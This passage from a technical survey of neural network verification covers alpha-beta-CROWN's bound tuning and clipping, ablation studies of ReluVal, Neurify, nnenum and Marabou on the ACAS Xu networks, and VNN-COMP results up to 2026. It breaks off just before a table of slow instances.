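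The best slope depends on the rest of the network. Take the expression max(0, z) − max(0, −z) − z again, which has to stay below 1 for z between −2 and 4. The first ReLU needs its upper line, (2/3)(z + 2). The second has a minus sign, so it needs its lower line, −αz, and subtracting that adds αz. The whole expression is therefore at most

(α − 1/3)z + 4/3

Its maximum over the interval is the larger of 2 − 2α (at z = −2) and 4α (at z = 4). The flat line, α = 0, gives an upper bound of 2, and α = 1 gives 4. The bound falls as α moves from either of these values towards 1/3, so small steps that lower the bound lead towards α = 1/3 from both sides. There the bound is 4/3, the same as the linear program's.

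This agreement is expected because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the best choice of α gives the same result as the linear program for given bounds on the hidden neurons. Alpha-CROWN can do better than the linear program because it also tunes α in the passes that bound the hidden neurons, whereas the linear program takes those bounds as fixed. The gradient steps are the same kind of calculation that trains a neural network, so existing GPU software can run them, but each step requires another pass through the network.

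### Beta: adding the conditions from ReLU splits

After a cut on an input, the subproblem is still a box and the backward pass works as before, but a ReLU split produces a subproblem that is not a box. Suppose a verifier splits on the first neuron in the two-input example and considers the case z₁ ≤ 0. The first ReLU now outputs 0, so f is at least −(5/18)(z₂ + 13). Minimising this over the box gives −5, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, but z₁ is 22 there, so the point is outside the case being considered.

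Beta-CROWN adds the missing condition to the bound. Since z₁ is never positive in this case, adding βz₁ with β ≥ 0 never raises the expression, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on f. At the point that violated this condition, the extra term adds 22β, so that point is no longer the minimum. With β = 25/18, the bound improves from −5 to about −2.8. Beta is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. The program tunes one multiplier per split by gradient steps, together with α.

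Beta also addresses a source of incompleteness. ReLU splits can contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them all. Xu and colleagues found that bound propagation alone cannot detect this, so they used a linear program when necessary. With multipliers, the contradiction can show up in the bound itself. For example, if z₁ is at least 1 everywhere in the box, no input satisfies the split z₁ ≤ 0, and βz₁ raises the bound without limit as β grows.

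Shiqi Wang, first author on the ReluVal and Neurify papers, also co-wrote *Fast and Complete* and was first author on *Beta-CROWN* (Wang and colleagues, 2021). The combined tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the verification competition that year.

### A thousand boxes in one batch

All boxes in a search share the network's weights and differ only in their limits and the slopes of their lines. A program can therefore stack the coefficients for 1,000 boxes and compute each matrix product for all of them in one GPU operation. Simplex solvers are much harder to run this way because each linear program follows its own sequence of pivots.

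Alpha-beta-CROWN spends far less time on each subproblem than BaBSB did. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the slowest ACAS Xu proof that alpha-beta-CROWN completed without clipping took 19.2 seconds and covered 5,474,527 subproblems, or about 285,000 per second. BaBSB had needed 1.81 seconds per subproblem. The two rates differ by a factor of about 500,000, but this is a poor measure of the difference in solve time, because BaBSB calculated tighter bounds and therefore needed far fewer subproblems. Xu and colleagues report a speedup of around 30 times over a basic branch and bound program that uses linear programs, and of up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. Those speedups include the effects of both the change of method and the move to a GPU.

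Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU procedure with Gurobi more directly on one part of the calculation, tightening hidden neurons' bounds under extra constraints. The GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, even though they stopped Gurobi after ten simplex iterations. The average error was below 0.001 for both.

### The configuration on ACAS Xu

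The developers publish a settings file for each competition benchmark. The software company MathWorks reproduces the 2023 file for ACAS Xu in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers, includes a nearly identical copy with comments, which Alberti added in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*.

| Setting | Value for ACAS Xu |
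|---|---|
| What to split | Inputs |
| Boxes per batch | 1,000 |
| Bounding method | CROWN at first, alpha-CROWN later |
| Gradient steps for α | 10 |
| Rule for choosing the input | "naive" at first, "sb" later |
| Patience before the later methods | 20 |
| Starting points for the attack | 10,000 |
| Order of the attack | "after" |

The verifier therefore doesn't use beta on ACAS Xu. The file sets a number of steps for beta-CROWN, but the search never splits a ReLU, so there are no split conditions for the multipliers to encode. Even alpha seems to be used only when plain CROWN hasn't settled an instance after about 20 rounds. The settings also make neurons share α values, which is faster but gives slightly looser bounds, according to the comment in CAISAR's copy.

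The two branching rules have only short names in the file. "Naive" probably means splitting the input with the widest range, as one of Bunel and colleagues' simpler verifiers did, and "sb" probably stands for smart branching. The "sb" rule has a threshold on coefficients, which suggests that it scores each input by its coefficient in the linear bound.

The order setting for the attack, a gradient-based search for counterexamples, is "after", although summaries of the tool often assume that the attack comes first. It is unclear exactly when the attack runs. If "after" means after the initial attempt at a proof without splitting, which the same file switches off, the attack would still run before branch and bound. An "attack patience" setting of 80 suggests that the program attacks again when a search takes a long time.

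With these settings the tool follows much the same refinement loop as ReluVal did in 2018. If the reading of "sb" is right, its score is also close to ReluVal's influence score, which multiplied a slope by an input's width. The tool takes the sloping lines for unstable neurons from Neurify, though with a different lower slope. The backward pass, the tuning of α and the batches are new. The tool seems to lack ReluVal's protection against rounding errors, since the developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report lists 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but no outward rounding.

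### Clipping away what a bound has already proved

A bound that fails on a whole box may still succeed on part of it. In the running example with α = 0, the expression is at most 4/3 − z/3. This bound reaches 2 on the interval from −2 to 4, which is too high, but it is below 1 wherever z is greater than 1, so that half of the interval needs no further work. Earlier versions of alpha-beta-CROWN ignored this information and split the whole box. Clip-and-Verify, which the developers added for the 2025 competition, uses it to shrink the box first. Here that leaves the interval from −2 to 1, where tuned lines give a bound of 2/3 and finish the proof.

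Setting α = 1/3 gives the best overall bound, the constant 4/3. This is tighter than the flat line's maximum of 2, but it proves nothing on any part of the interval.

With several inputs, the unproved part is usually not a box, because the linear bound cuts it off at an angle. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. One, relaxed clipping, replaces the unproved part with the smallest box that contains it. For a single constraint, computing this box takes one short formula per input. The program can split a box first and then use the parent's bound to clip each half separately, which Zhou and colleagues call reordering.

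Complete clipping keeps the constraint exact and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual hidden neurons. In the two-input example, beta-CROWN left the case z₁ ≤ 0 with a bound of −2.8 because it still used the old range for z₂, −13 to 5. Updating the ranges of all hidden neurons after every split would have taken too much computation. Complete clipping bounds z₂ by maximising z₂ − βz₁ over the box. With β = 5, the terms in x₁ cancel and leave 34x₂ − 37, which is at most −3. The second neuron is therefore inactive whenever the first is, so f is exactly 0 and this half of the problem is finished.

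The program finds β without gradient steps. With one constraint, the best value is either 0 or a value at which some input's coefficient is zero, here 1/7 or 5, so the program sorts these candidates and picks the best one. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which no longer guarantees the best result. On ACAS Xu, the constraints come from the output bounds rather than from ReLU splits, so the calculation uses multipliers even though beta-CROWN itself is not used.

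### The developers' times

Zhou and colleagues report how long four versions of the tool took on the provable instances of the competition's ACAS Xu set. They used a machine with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU and 32 virtual processor cores, and limited each instance to 120 seconds. Instances 65 and 73 were much harder than the rest.

| Version | Proofs | Subproblems | Total seconds | Number 65 | Number 73 | Average of the others |
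|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 138 | 7,154,387 | 280.5 | Timeout | 19.2 | 1.03 |
| Relaxed | 139 | 3,124,100 | 151.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| Relaxed, reordered | 139 | 2,557,715 | 150.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| Relaxed and complete | 139 | 1,533,068 | 168.6 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.10 |

The totals suggest that clipping nearly halved the running time, but most of that difference comes from one instance. According to Zhou and colleagues, the totals cover only verified instances. The first row adds up only if it also includes 120 seconds for the timeout: 137 easy instances at 1.03 seconds make 141, number 73 adds 19, and the timeout brings the sum to 280. Without the timeout, the version without clipping proved 138 instances in about 160 seconds, while the best version with clipping proved 139 in 150. (Zhou and colleagues also mark the first row with a symbol that elsewhere in their paper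 denotes figures from the 2024 competition, so it may come from different hardware.)

Clipping cut the time on number 73, one of the two hard instances, from 19.2 seconds to 2.6. It proved the other, number 65, in 7 to 9 seconds, which the older version had not proved in 120 seconds. Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but each took longer. On number 65 it processed about 77,000 subproblems per second, compared with 204,000 for relaxed clipping.

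The two hard instances, numbers 65 and 73, are probably property 2 on N3,3 and N4,2. This assumes that the competition's list takes the 45 networks property by property and that the numbering starts at zero. ReluVal had taken roughly two hours on each of these two instances.

The tool's core has changed little since then. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the developers list the same methods as the year before, and the tool again ran on a machine with an Nvidia A10G GPU.

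### Does a GPU help on 300 neurons?

No published test seems to have run the same version of alpha-beta-CROWN on ACAS Xu with and without a GPU, so we can only estimate the GPU's effect on verification time from indirect evidence.

A single box is far too little work to keep a GPU busy. Each operation takes a few microseconds to launch, whether it multiplies matrices for one box or for 1,000. Batching spreads that launch time over many boxes, but a search starts with one box and needs ten rounds of halving before it can fill a batch of 1,000.

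Even full batches probably leave most of the hardware idle. If the tool recalculates every neuron's bounds for every box, processing 285,000 boxes per second requires roughly 0.8 trillion multiplications per second. That is about 2% of an RTX 4090's 32-bit arithmetic capacity, so launching operations and moving data may well take longer than the arithmetic. An ordinary processor would need 77 cores to do the same work at the same speed, assuming a plausible rate of ten billion multiplications per second per core.

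Most ACAS Xu instances never get that far. The 137 easier ones averaged 12,615 subproblems without clipping, which would take less than 0.05 seconds at the top rate, yet the average solve time was 1.03 seconds. Relaxed clipping nearly halved the number of subproblems but saved only 0.02 seconds. Almost all of the solve time must therefore be spent on other things, such as starting the program, preparing the GPU, running the attack or working through the first, nearly empty batches. The published figures do not separate these. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust its time limits accordingly.

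A GPU gives no advantage on these instances. DPNeurifyFV, the descendant of Neurify, averaged 0.3 seconds per proof on a single thread of an old desktop processor. CAISAR's configuration runs alpha-beta-CROWN on ACAS Xu with the GPU switched off.

The GPU matters more when a proof needs millions of boxes, though many processor cores can be just as fast. If number 73 is property 2 on N4,2, alpha-beta-CROWN took 19 seconds to prove it without clipping, while nnenum took about 15 seconds in 2020 on a server with 48 cores and no GPU. Clipping reduced alpha-beta-CROWN's time to 2.6 seconds by cutting the number of subproblems by 96%.

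## Ablation tests: what each algorithmic idea contributed

One verifier may be faster than another because it has a better algorithm, but also because of its programming language, its linear programming solver or the machine it runs on. An ablation test separates these causes by switching one component on or off while the networks, properties and machine stay the same. Such tests on ACAS Xu exist for ReluVal, nnenum, Marabou and the clipping method in alpha-beta-CROWN. Neurify's ablation tests used other networks.

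### ReluVal: symbolic bounds, choice of input, monotonicity

Wang and colleagues measured how much each of ReluVal's three main components reduced running time and search depth (the number of nested cuts). The last column shows the time reductions converted to speedups.

| Component | Average depth | Greatest depth | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic bounds | −49.28% | −42.06% | −99.99% | about 10,000 |
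| Cutting the most influential input | −10.85% | −10.65% | −96.04% | 25 |
| Monotonicity check | −0.497% | −0.325% | −16.91% | 1.2 |

The stated baseline for all three is a program that propagates plain intervals and repeatedly halves the input box. For the choice of input, however, Wang and colleagues make a more specific comparison, with a program that splits the inputs in a fixed order. They do not say whether that program already used symbolic bounds, or which components were active when they tested the monotonicity check, so it is unclear whether the factor of 25 comes on top of the factor of 10,000.

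A 10,000-fold speedup is plausible for a network with five inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, symbolic bounds reduce the error in the calculated output range by 85.67%, to about a seventh of its size. With plain intervals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the boxes, so reaching the same accuracy by cutting alone would take about seven pieces per input, or 7⁵ ≈ 17,000 boxes. This estimate is rough because ReluVal does not cut the region evenly, but it is of the same order as the measured speedup.

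A small reduction in depth can also save a lot of time, because each additional level of cuts can double the number of boxes. So choosing a better input to cut could make the program 25 times as fast while reducing the average depth by only 11%. The monotonicity check hardly changed the depth, and Wang and colleagues found that it helped most when the search was deep.

The ReluVal paper does not name the instances used in these tests, but most were probably easy. If plain intervals take 10,000 times as long, an instance that ReluVal solves in one minute would take the baseline program about a week. On property 3, where ReluVal averaged about 450 seconds per network, the baseline would take about 52 days per network. The measured speedups may therefore not carry over to the hard instances.

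### Neurify: component tests on image networks

Neurify replaced ReluVal's constant bounds on unstable neurons with sloping lines, and it can split on neurons instead of inputs. Wang and colleagues tested both changes on networks that recognise handwritten digits.

On three fully connected networks, the sloping lines gave calculated output ranges about half as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues added the lines to ReluVal and kept its input splitting, the program settled 15% more cases on average. Neurify, which combines the same lines with neuron splitting, settled up to 65% more cases than this modified ReluVal.

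They also ran a convolutional network with about 4,800 ReLUs on 100 images, with and without neuron splitting. Neuron splitting reduced the number of timeouts from 58 to 12 when each pixel could change by up to 5, and from 100 to 45 when each could change by up to 25. Over all eight sizes of change, neuron splitting settled an average of 19 more images.

These results do not explain why Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu. Neuron splitting matters most for networks with many inputs, and Neurify may not have used it on ACAS Xu. Wu and colleagues, who ran the program in 2020, report that on ACAS Xu it repeatedly divides the input region and samples random points to look for counterexamples, and that it calls a linear programming solver only on other networks. The Neurify paper, however, describes the search on 37 ACAS Xu proofs as constraint refinement, its name for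 neuron splitting.

If Wu and colleagues are right, the sloping lines probably account for most of the gain, because both programs split inputs in the same way. The obvious test would be to run ReluVal with sloping lines on ACAS Xu, but Wang and colleagues report results for that program only on the digit networks. The published ACAS Xu times for ReluVal and Neurify can't replace that test, because the two papers list different numbers of processor cores.

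### nnenum: one option at a time

nnenum has the most detailed ablation of these programs. Bak et al. ran ten versions on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per instance, and published the time for every run. Those times make it possible to compare versions on exactly the same proofs, which avoids the problem of timeouts.

The table gives the number of instances each version solved and its total time on two sets of proofs. The first set covers the 42 networks that satisfy property 3, and every version finished it. The second covers 14 networks on property 1, which has a much larger input region. The totals are approximate because Bak et al. rounded most times to whole seconds. Each version adds to the one in the row above, except that the two ways of shrinking the zonotope are alternatives. All versions except the last used one thread.

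| Version | Solved, of 180 | Property 3, seconds | Property 1, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 3,480 | – |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 3,370 | – |
| Neuron ranges instead of copied sets | 131 | 1,640 | – |
| Sample point | 147 | 805 | 5,740 |
| Zonotope prefilter | 147 | 425 | 5,740 |
| Whole layer checked at once | 152 | 330 | 4,160 |
| Zonotope shrunk by linear programs | 157 | 465 | 2,590 |
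| Zonotope shrunk by simple arithmetic | 166 | 305 | 1,740 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 90 | 370 |

The 34 additional instances that depth-first search solved are all violations of property 2, on which breadth-first search solved none. Changing the search order cut the time for the property 3 proofs by only 3%.

The next speedup came from changing how nnenum tests whether a neuron is stable. Originally, it made two copies of the star set, required the neuron to be negative in one and positive in the other, and checked whether each copy contained any points. Calculating the neuron's lowest and highest values instead halved the time on property 3, even though nnenum uses only their signs. Using the sample point then removed one of the two linear programs in most cases and halved the time again.

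The zonotope prefilter almost halved the time on property 3 but made no difference on the 14 property 1 proofs. Those proofs usually involve more splits, and the zonotope doesn't reflect a split unless nnenum shrinks it. This is why simple shrinking made nnenum 2.4 times as fast on property 1 but only about 8% faster on property 3. If Bak et al. had tested only property 3, shrinking would have seemed barely useful.

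Simple shrinking was faster on both sets than the tighter version, which uses linear programs. On property 3, nnenum took 465 seconds with the linear programs, compared with 330 seconds without any shrinking.

Bak et al. also tested the zonotope without the sample point. On property 3, the sample point alone made nnenum 2.0 times as fast, and the zonotope alone made it 2.4 times as fast. If their effects were independent, the two together would have made it about five times as fast, but the measured speedup was 3.9. Both save time by avoiding linear programs, and they often avoid the same ones, so the apparent contribution of each depends on which one the developers add first.

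Running 12 threads on the laptop's six cores made nnenum 4.7 times as fast on property 1. It was only 3.4 times as fast on property 3, partly because starting the program took 0.6 seconds per instance, which added up to about 25 of the remaining 90 seconds.

The time needed to find a violation changed less predictably because several threads search different parts of the region at once. For property 2, it fell from 94 seconds to two on network N2,9, a much larger drop than 12 threads could achieve by sharing the same work. On N3,6, it rose from two seconds to five.

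### Marabou: how to divide an instance

Wu and colleagues tested Marabou's options on the same 180 instances, giving each run eight cores and one hour. Every version found the same number of violations.

| Version | Violations found | Seconds | Proofs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input splitting | 45 | 4,884 | 130 | 48,954 |
| ReLU splitting | 45 | 5,009 | 125 | 45,036 |
| Input splitting, ordering rule | 45 | 5,480 | 131 | 51,413 |
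| Input splitting, preprocessing | 45 | 8,419 | 130 | 50,828 |
| Input splitting, both | 45 | 7,244 | 131 | 53,717 |

ReLU splitting took 20% longer than input splitting, counting each timeout as 3,600 seconds. This is a small difference for networks with so few inputs, but the test varied only how Marabou divides an instance among its cores. In both versions, the solver splits on ReLUs within each piece.

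The ordering rule, which tries the case with the wider range first, found more violations on the digit networks. On ACAS Xu, it took 12% longer to find the same 45 violations, but it completed one more proof. That proof could account for the entire increase in proof time, since the increase is less than an hour.

Preprocessing increased the time for violations by 72%, or 79 seconds per instance. Most of this is probably fixed overhead, since one pass over 300 neurons, at up to two seconds each, takes up to 75 seconds on eight cores. The pass must finish before the search starts, even when the search would find a counterexample quickly. For proofs, the average increase was only 14 seconds, so simplifying the search probably made up for much of the preprocessing time. Wu and colleagues found that preprocessing helped more on the image networks.

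Wu and colleagues also mention two rules for choosing which input to cut. One takes the input with the widest range, and the other samples the network repeatedly to estimate which cut would help most. Both worked reasonably well on ACAS Xu, but sampling added considerable overhead. They give no separate times for the two rules.

### Tighter bounds can cost more than they save

Clipping in alpha-beta-CROWN provides a second comparison between a loose, fast method and a tighter, slower one. Relaxed clipping uses essentially the same formula as nnenum's simple shrinking, but nnenum applies it to ReLU splits rather than output bounds.

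In the ACAS Xu test by Zhou and colleagues, adding complete clipping to the reordered relaxed version reduced the number of subproblems by 40% but raised the total time by 12%. It saved time only on instance 65, one of the two hard ones.

After clipping a box, the program has to update the bounds on the hidden neurons. It can repeat the full calculation, or it can evaluate the stored linear expressions over the smaller box. The stored expressions are faster to evaluate but give looser bounds, because their slopes were chosen for the original box. Zhou and colleagues give an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where the full calculation can take ten seconds per subproblem and evaluating the stored expressions takes 0.3 seconds. The difference should be smaller on ACAS Xu, because the full calculation is much less work with only 300 neurons.

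A tighter bound saves time only if solving the subproblems it removes would have taken longer than the extra calculation. ReluVal's symbolic bounds easily saved time, because each calculation takes more work than with plain intervals but far fewer are needed. On property 3, the linear programs that shrink nnenum's zonotope added more time than they saved. Complete clipping saved almost as much time as it added, and might do better on a set with more hard instances.

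### Comparing the effects

ReluVal's symbolic bounds had a far larger effect than anything in nnenum's ablation. On the property 3 proofs, all of nnenum's single-threaded improvements together made it about 11 times as fast. Their effect was smaller mainly because they reduce the work on each path but not the number of paths, while ReluVal's symbolic bounds and its choice of which input to split reduce the number of boxes, which can grow exponentially with the depth of the search.

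The size of each gain also depends on the baseline. Plain intervals are a very weak one, so almost any method that tracks shared inputs would compare well with them. A program that already uses Neurify's sloping lines would gain much less from another improvement to its bounds. Cutting inputs in a fixed sequence is also a weak baseline, because it ignores both the width of an input's range and its effect on the output. ReluVal's factor of 25 therefore shows that a fixed sequence is a poor choice, but not that influence scores are much better than cutting the widest range.

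Ideas for finding counterexamples had the least consistent effects. Depth-first search helped nnenum greatly on property 2 but hardly helped with proofs. Marabou's ordering rule did not speed up the search for violations on ACAS Xu. Wu and colleagues attribute Neurify's results on violations partly to luck in its guesses. The measured benefit of these ideas depends heavily on how many test instances have violations and how hard those violations are to find.

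None of these studies combines symbolic bounds, influence scores, star sets, clipping and the various search orders in one program. Multiplying the separate speedups would not give a meaningful total, because some ideas serve the same purpose and others work only in combination, as nnenum's zonotope and the shrinking step do on property 1. Even within nnenum, testing every combination of six options would require 64 versions and take up to 80 days, because each version can need up to 30 hours for 180 instances with a ten-minute limit on each.

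The developers also chose some options using the same kinds of instances they tested them on. Bak et al. acknowledge that they may have overfitted their improvements to ACAS Xu, although they consider its mix of easy and hard instances fairly general. Wu and colleagues chose Marabou's parameters by trying many combinations on a small subset of their benchmarks. The best settings may therefore look somewhat better in these tests than they would on new networks.

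## Competition results on shared hardware, 2020 to 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared whole programs every year since 2020, whereas ablation tests measure one component of one program. For most of its history, it has provided what researchers need for such comparisons: the same instances, comparable machines and someone other than the developers to run the tests.

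Each team submits a finished tool and chooses its settings, so the results can show which tool settles an ACAS Xu instance fastest on a rented machine, but not which idea made it fast. Alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, for example, differ in how they bound the outputs, what they split and what hardware they use, and nobody enters a version that changes only one of these.

The organisers have changed the rules almost every year:

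| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | First competition, without common machines or file formats |
| 2021 | Standard machines, and standard formats for networks and properties |
| 2022 | Automatic evaluation and a standard format for counterexamples |
| 2024 | Two tracks, both scored |
| 2025 | No bonus for speed; two alternative checks of counterexamples |
| 2026 | A single, revised check of counterexamples; new version of the property format |

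ACAS Xu was part of the competition in 2022 but did not count towards the scores, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

### Machines and time limits

The first competition did not use common machines, so its times are no easier to compare than times from separate papers. In 2025 and 2026 the organisers ran every tool on machines rented from Amazon Web Services. Each team chose one of three machine types, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as equal in cost.

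| Type | Virtual cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

A team that picks the machine without a GPU gets twice as many cores as a team that picks the A10G machine. No team picked the V100 machine in either year. A tool can run on a GPU machine without using the GPU on ACAS Xu. NNV ran on the A10G machine, but its developers say that only its probabilistic method uses the GPU, so its exact proofs used only the 32 virtual cores.

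A "benchmark" in the competition is a set of related instances whose time limits may total at most six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* gives a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and the organisers used the same limit in 2026. Together, the 186 limits come to 24 seconds less than the maximum, so the limit follows from the six-hour cap and not from any judgement of how long the proofs should take. With this limit, the competition cannot record a solve time much above two minutes, however hard the instance.

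The organisers adjust these limits for each tool's start-up time, which is its shortest time on the trivial test networks. In 2026, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a newcomer. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 5.6 seconds to start, yet the 2026 results list several of its ACAS Xu proofs at under 0.3 seconds, so the published instance times must exclude start-up.

### Points, penalties and counterexamples

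A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a violation. It earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, a larger penalty than in 2022. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, then add up the scores over all benchmarks.

Fast tools earned extra points until 2024. Since 2025, teams have earned no extra points for cutting a solve time from 20 seconds to one, so some tools could probably be faster on ACAS Xu than their results suggest.

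Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the property, every tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once checking counterexamples exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerant check accepts more counterexamples, and each additional one can cause another tool's proof to be scored as wrong. The table covers all benchmarks in the regular track, not only ACAS Xu.

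| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Whether NNV or nnenum came fifth also depended on the choice of check. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked. A property can hold exactly as written and fail once its limits are relaxed, in which case a tool that proves the original and a tool that refutes the relaxed version are both right.

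The organisers settled on a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the network's output is recalculated with a fixed version of the software. If that output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof.

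### The field in 2025 and 2026

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 1,567 points under the exact check, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bound calculations with the conflict analysis of SAT solvers, and its developers do not tune it for each benchmark. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates zonotopes through the network and splits the inputs of small networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes and processes them in batches on a GPU. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples and optimises the network's outputs without examining its internals.

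All seven returned in 2026, and six new tools joined them:

- **Vibecheck**, from Stony Brook University, combines several of the methods in this field, including star sets, zonotopes and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers, who also entered nnenum, built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.
- **Bright**, from the University of Kent, is a branch and bound verifier that runs on a GPU.
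- **n2v**, from Vanderbilt University, is a Python successor to NNV.
- **ACT**, from the University of New South Wales, combines testing with branch and bound.
- **SuperSimple**, from RWTH Aachen University, is a deliberately basic tool for comparison. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then alpha-CROWN on the whole input region, and gives up if neither proves the property.
- **Agate**, by David Shriver, was an early version that split inputs and propagated plain intervals.

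Marabou took part in neither year, so the latest two competitions contain no times for the successor to Reluplex.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won again in 2026 with 2,344 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, and PyRAT scored 1,814. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds, branch and bound and a GPU. That conclusion describes the overall ranking, in which nnenum came eleventh, but the ACAS Xu times show a quite different pattern.

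### ACAS Xu in 2026

The 186 instances consist of 139 on which the property holds and 47 with violations.

| Tool | Proofs | Violations | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1,840 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 1,830 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 | 1,790 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 1,770 |
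| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 1,680 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 1,570 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 1,330 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 1,180 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | −6,050 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance in the set within two minutes. The points do not reflect the large differences in speed. The next table gives each tool's median time in seconds over the instances it solved, calculated from the individual results. Some figures for alpha-beta-CROWN are estimates.

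| Tool | Start-up | All instances | Property 1, proofs | Property 2, violations | Properties 3 and 4, proofs | Slowest instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 | 0.24 | 5.0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 77.5 |
| PyRAT | 7.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 25.4 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 5.6 | about 1.4 | about 2 | 0.3 | about 1.4 | at least 12.9 |
| Vibecheck | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 18.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 3.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0.06 | 11.5 | 43.0 |
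| NNV | 8.2 | 18.0 | 20 | 7.3 | 18 | 98.3 |

The fastest of these tools on a typical instance was nnenum, which ran on the machine without a GPU. It was also the fastest of all 13 tools on nearly every proof of properties 3 and 4. Its 42 proofs of property 3 took 17 seconds in total, or about 55 seconds including start-up. Reluplex took 28,156 seconds for the same proofs in 2017.

The other tools rank differently when start-up time is included. A single typical instance would then take about 1.1 seconds with nnenum, 5 with Vibecheck, 7 with alpha-beta-CROWN, 9 with PyRAT and 26 with NNV.

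nnenum is still slow on property 1, where loose bounds are enough for a proof. It needed about 490 seconds in total for the 45 networks, while PyRAT needed about 73. Neurify had taken 459 seconds in 2018 with eight cores, so on this property nnenum was no faster than a program eight years older, despite having 64 virtual cores. Its slowest proof, on N2,9, took 77.5 seconds. PyRAT proved the same instance in 1.9.

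### Fixed stages account for many of the times

Several tools took almost the same time on every instance with the same result. NNV took between 7.2 and 8.3 seconds to find each of the 47 violations, and at least 17.6 seconds for every proof. NeuralSAT found most violations in under 0.2 seconds but took at least 11 seconds for every proof. SobolBox took about 66 seconds on nearly every instance where it reported that the property holds.

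These tools probably run in fixed stages. NNV's developers say that the tool first simulates the network on a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample, and calculates output sets only if it finds none. On easy instances, the solve time then mostly reflects how long the developers let the first stage run, and they have little reason to shorten it without a bonus for speed.

Alpha-beta-CROWN's times show a similar jump. Its fastest proofs took about 0.27 seconds, and the next fastest about 1.4. SuperSimple, which uses the same bounding methods without splitting, helps to explain the gap. Its proofs took about 6.5 or 9.6 seconds, probably depending on whether they succeeded with CROWN or with alpha-CROWN. The properties that alpha-beta-CROWN proved in 0.27 seconds are among those that SuperSimple proved in about 6.5. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore seems to finish at once when the first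 bound is good enough, and otherwise to need about another second before it can reach any result. The results do not show whether it spends that second on a failed attack, on preparing the search or on something else.

SuperSimple completed 54 of the 84 ACAS Xu proofs for the easier properties, 3 and 4, with a single region, so without branch and bound. Those 54 proofs therefore test only how quickly a tool can calculate one set of bounds. SuperSimple completed none of the 55 proofs for the other properties with a single region.

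### The instances that remain slow

The competition numbers its ACAS Xu instances from 0 to 185, going through the networks for one property before starting the next. The 2026 results confirm this order, because the violations of properties 3 and 4 appear exactly where networks N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 should be among the 45 networks. Instances 65 and 73, by far the hardest in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, are therefore property 2 on N3,3 and N4,2.

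Times are in seconds, and a dash means that the tool did not settle the instance.

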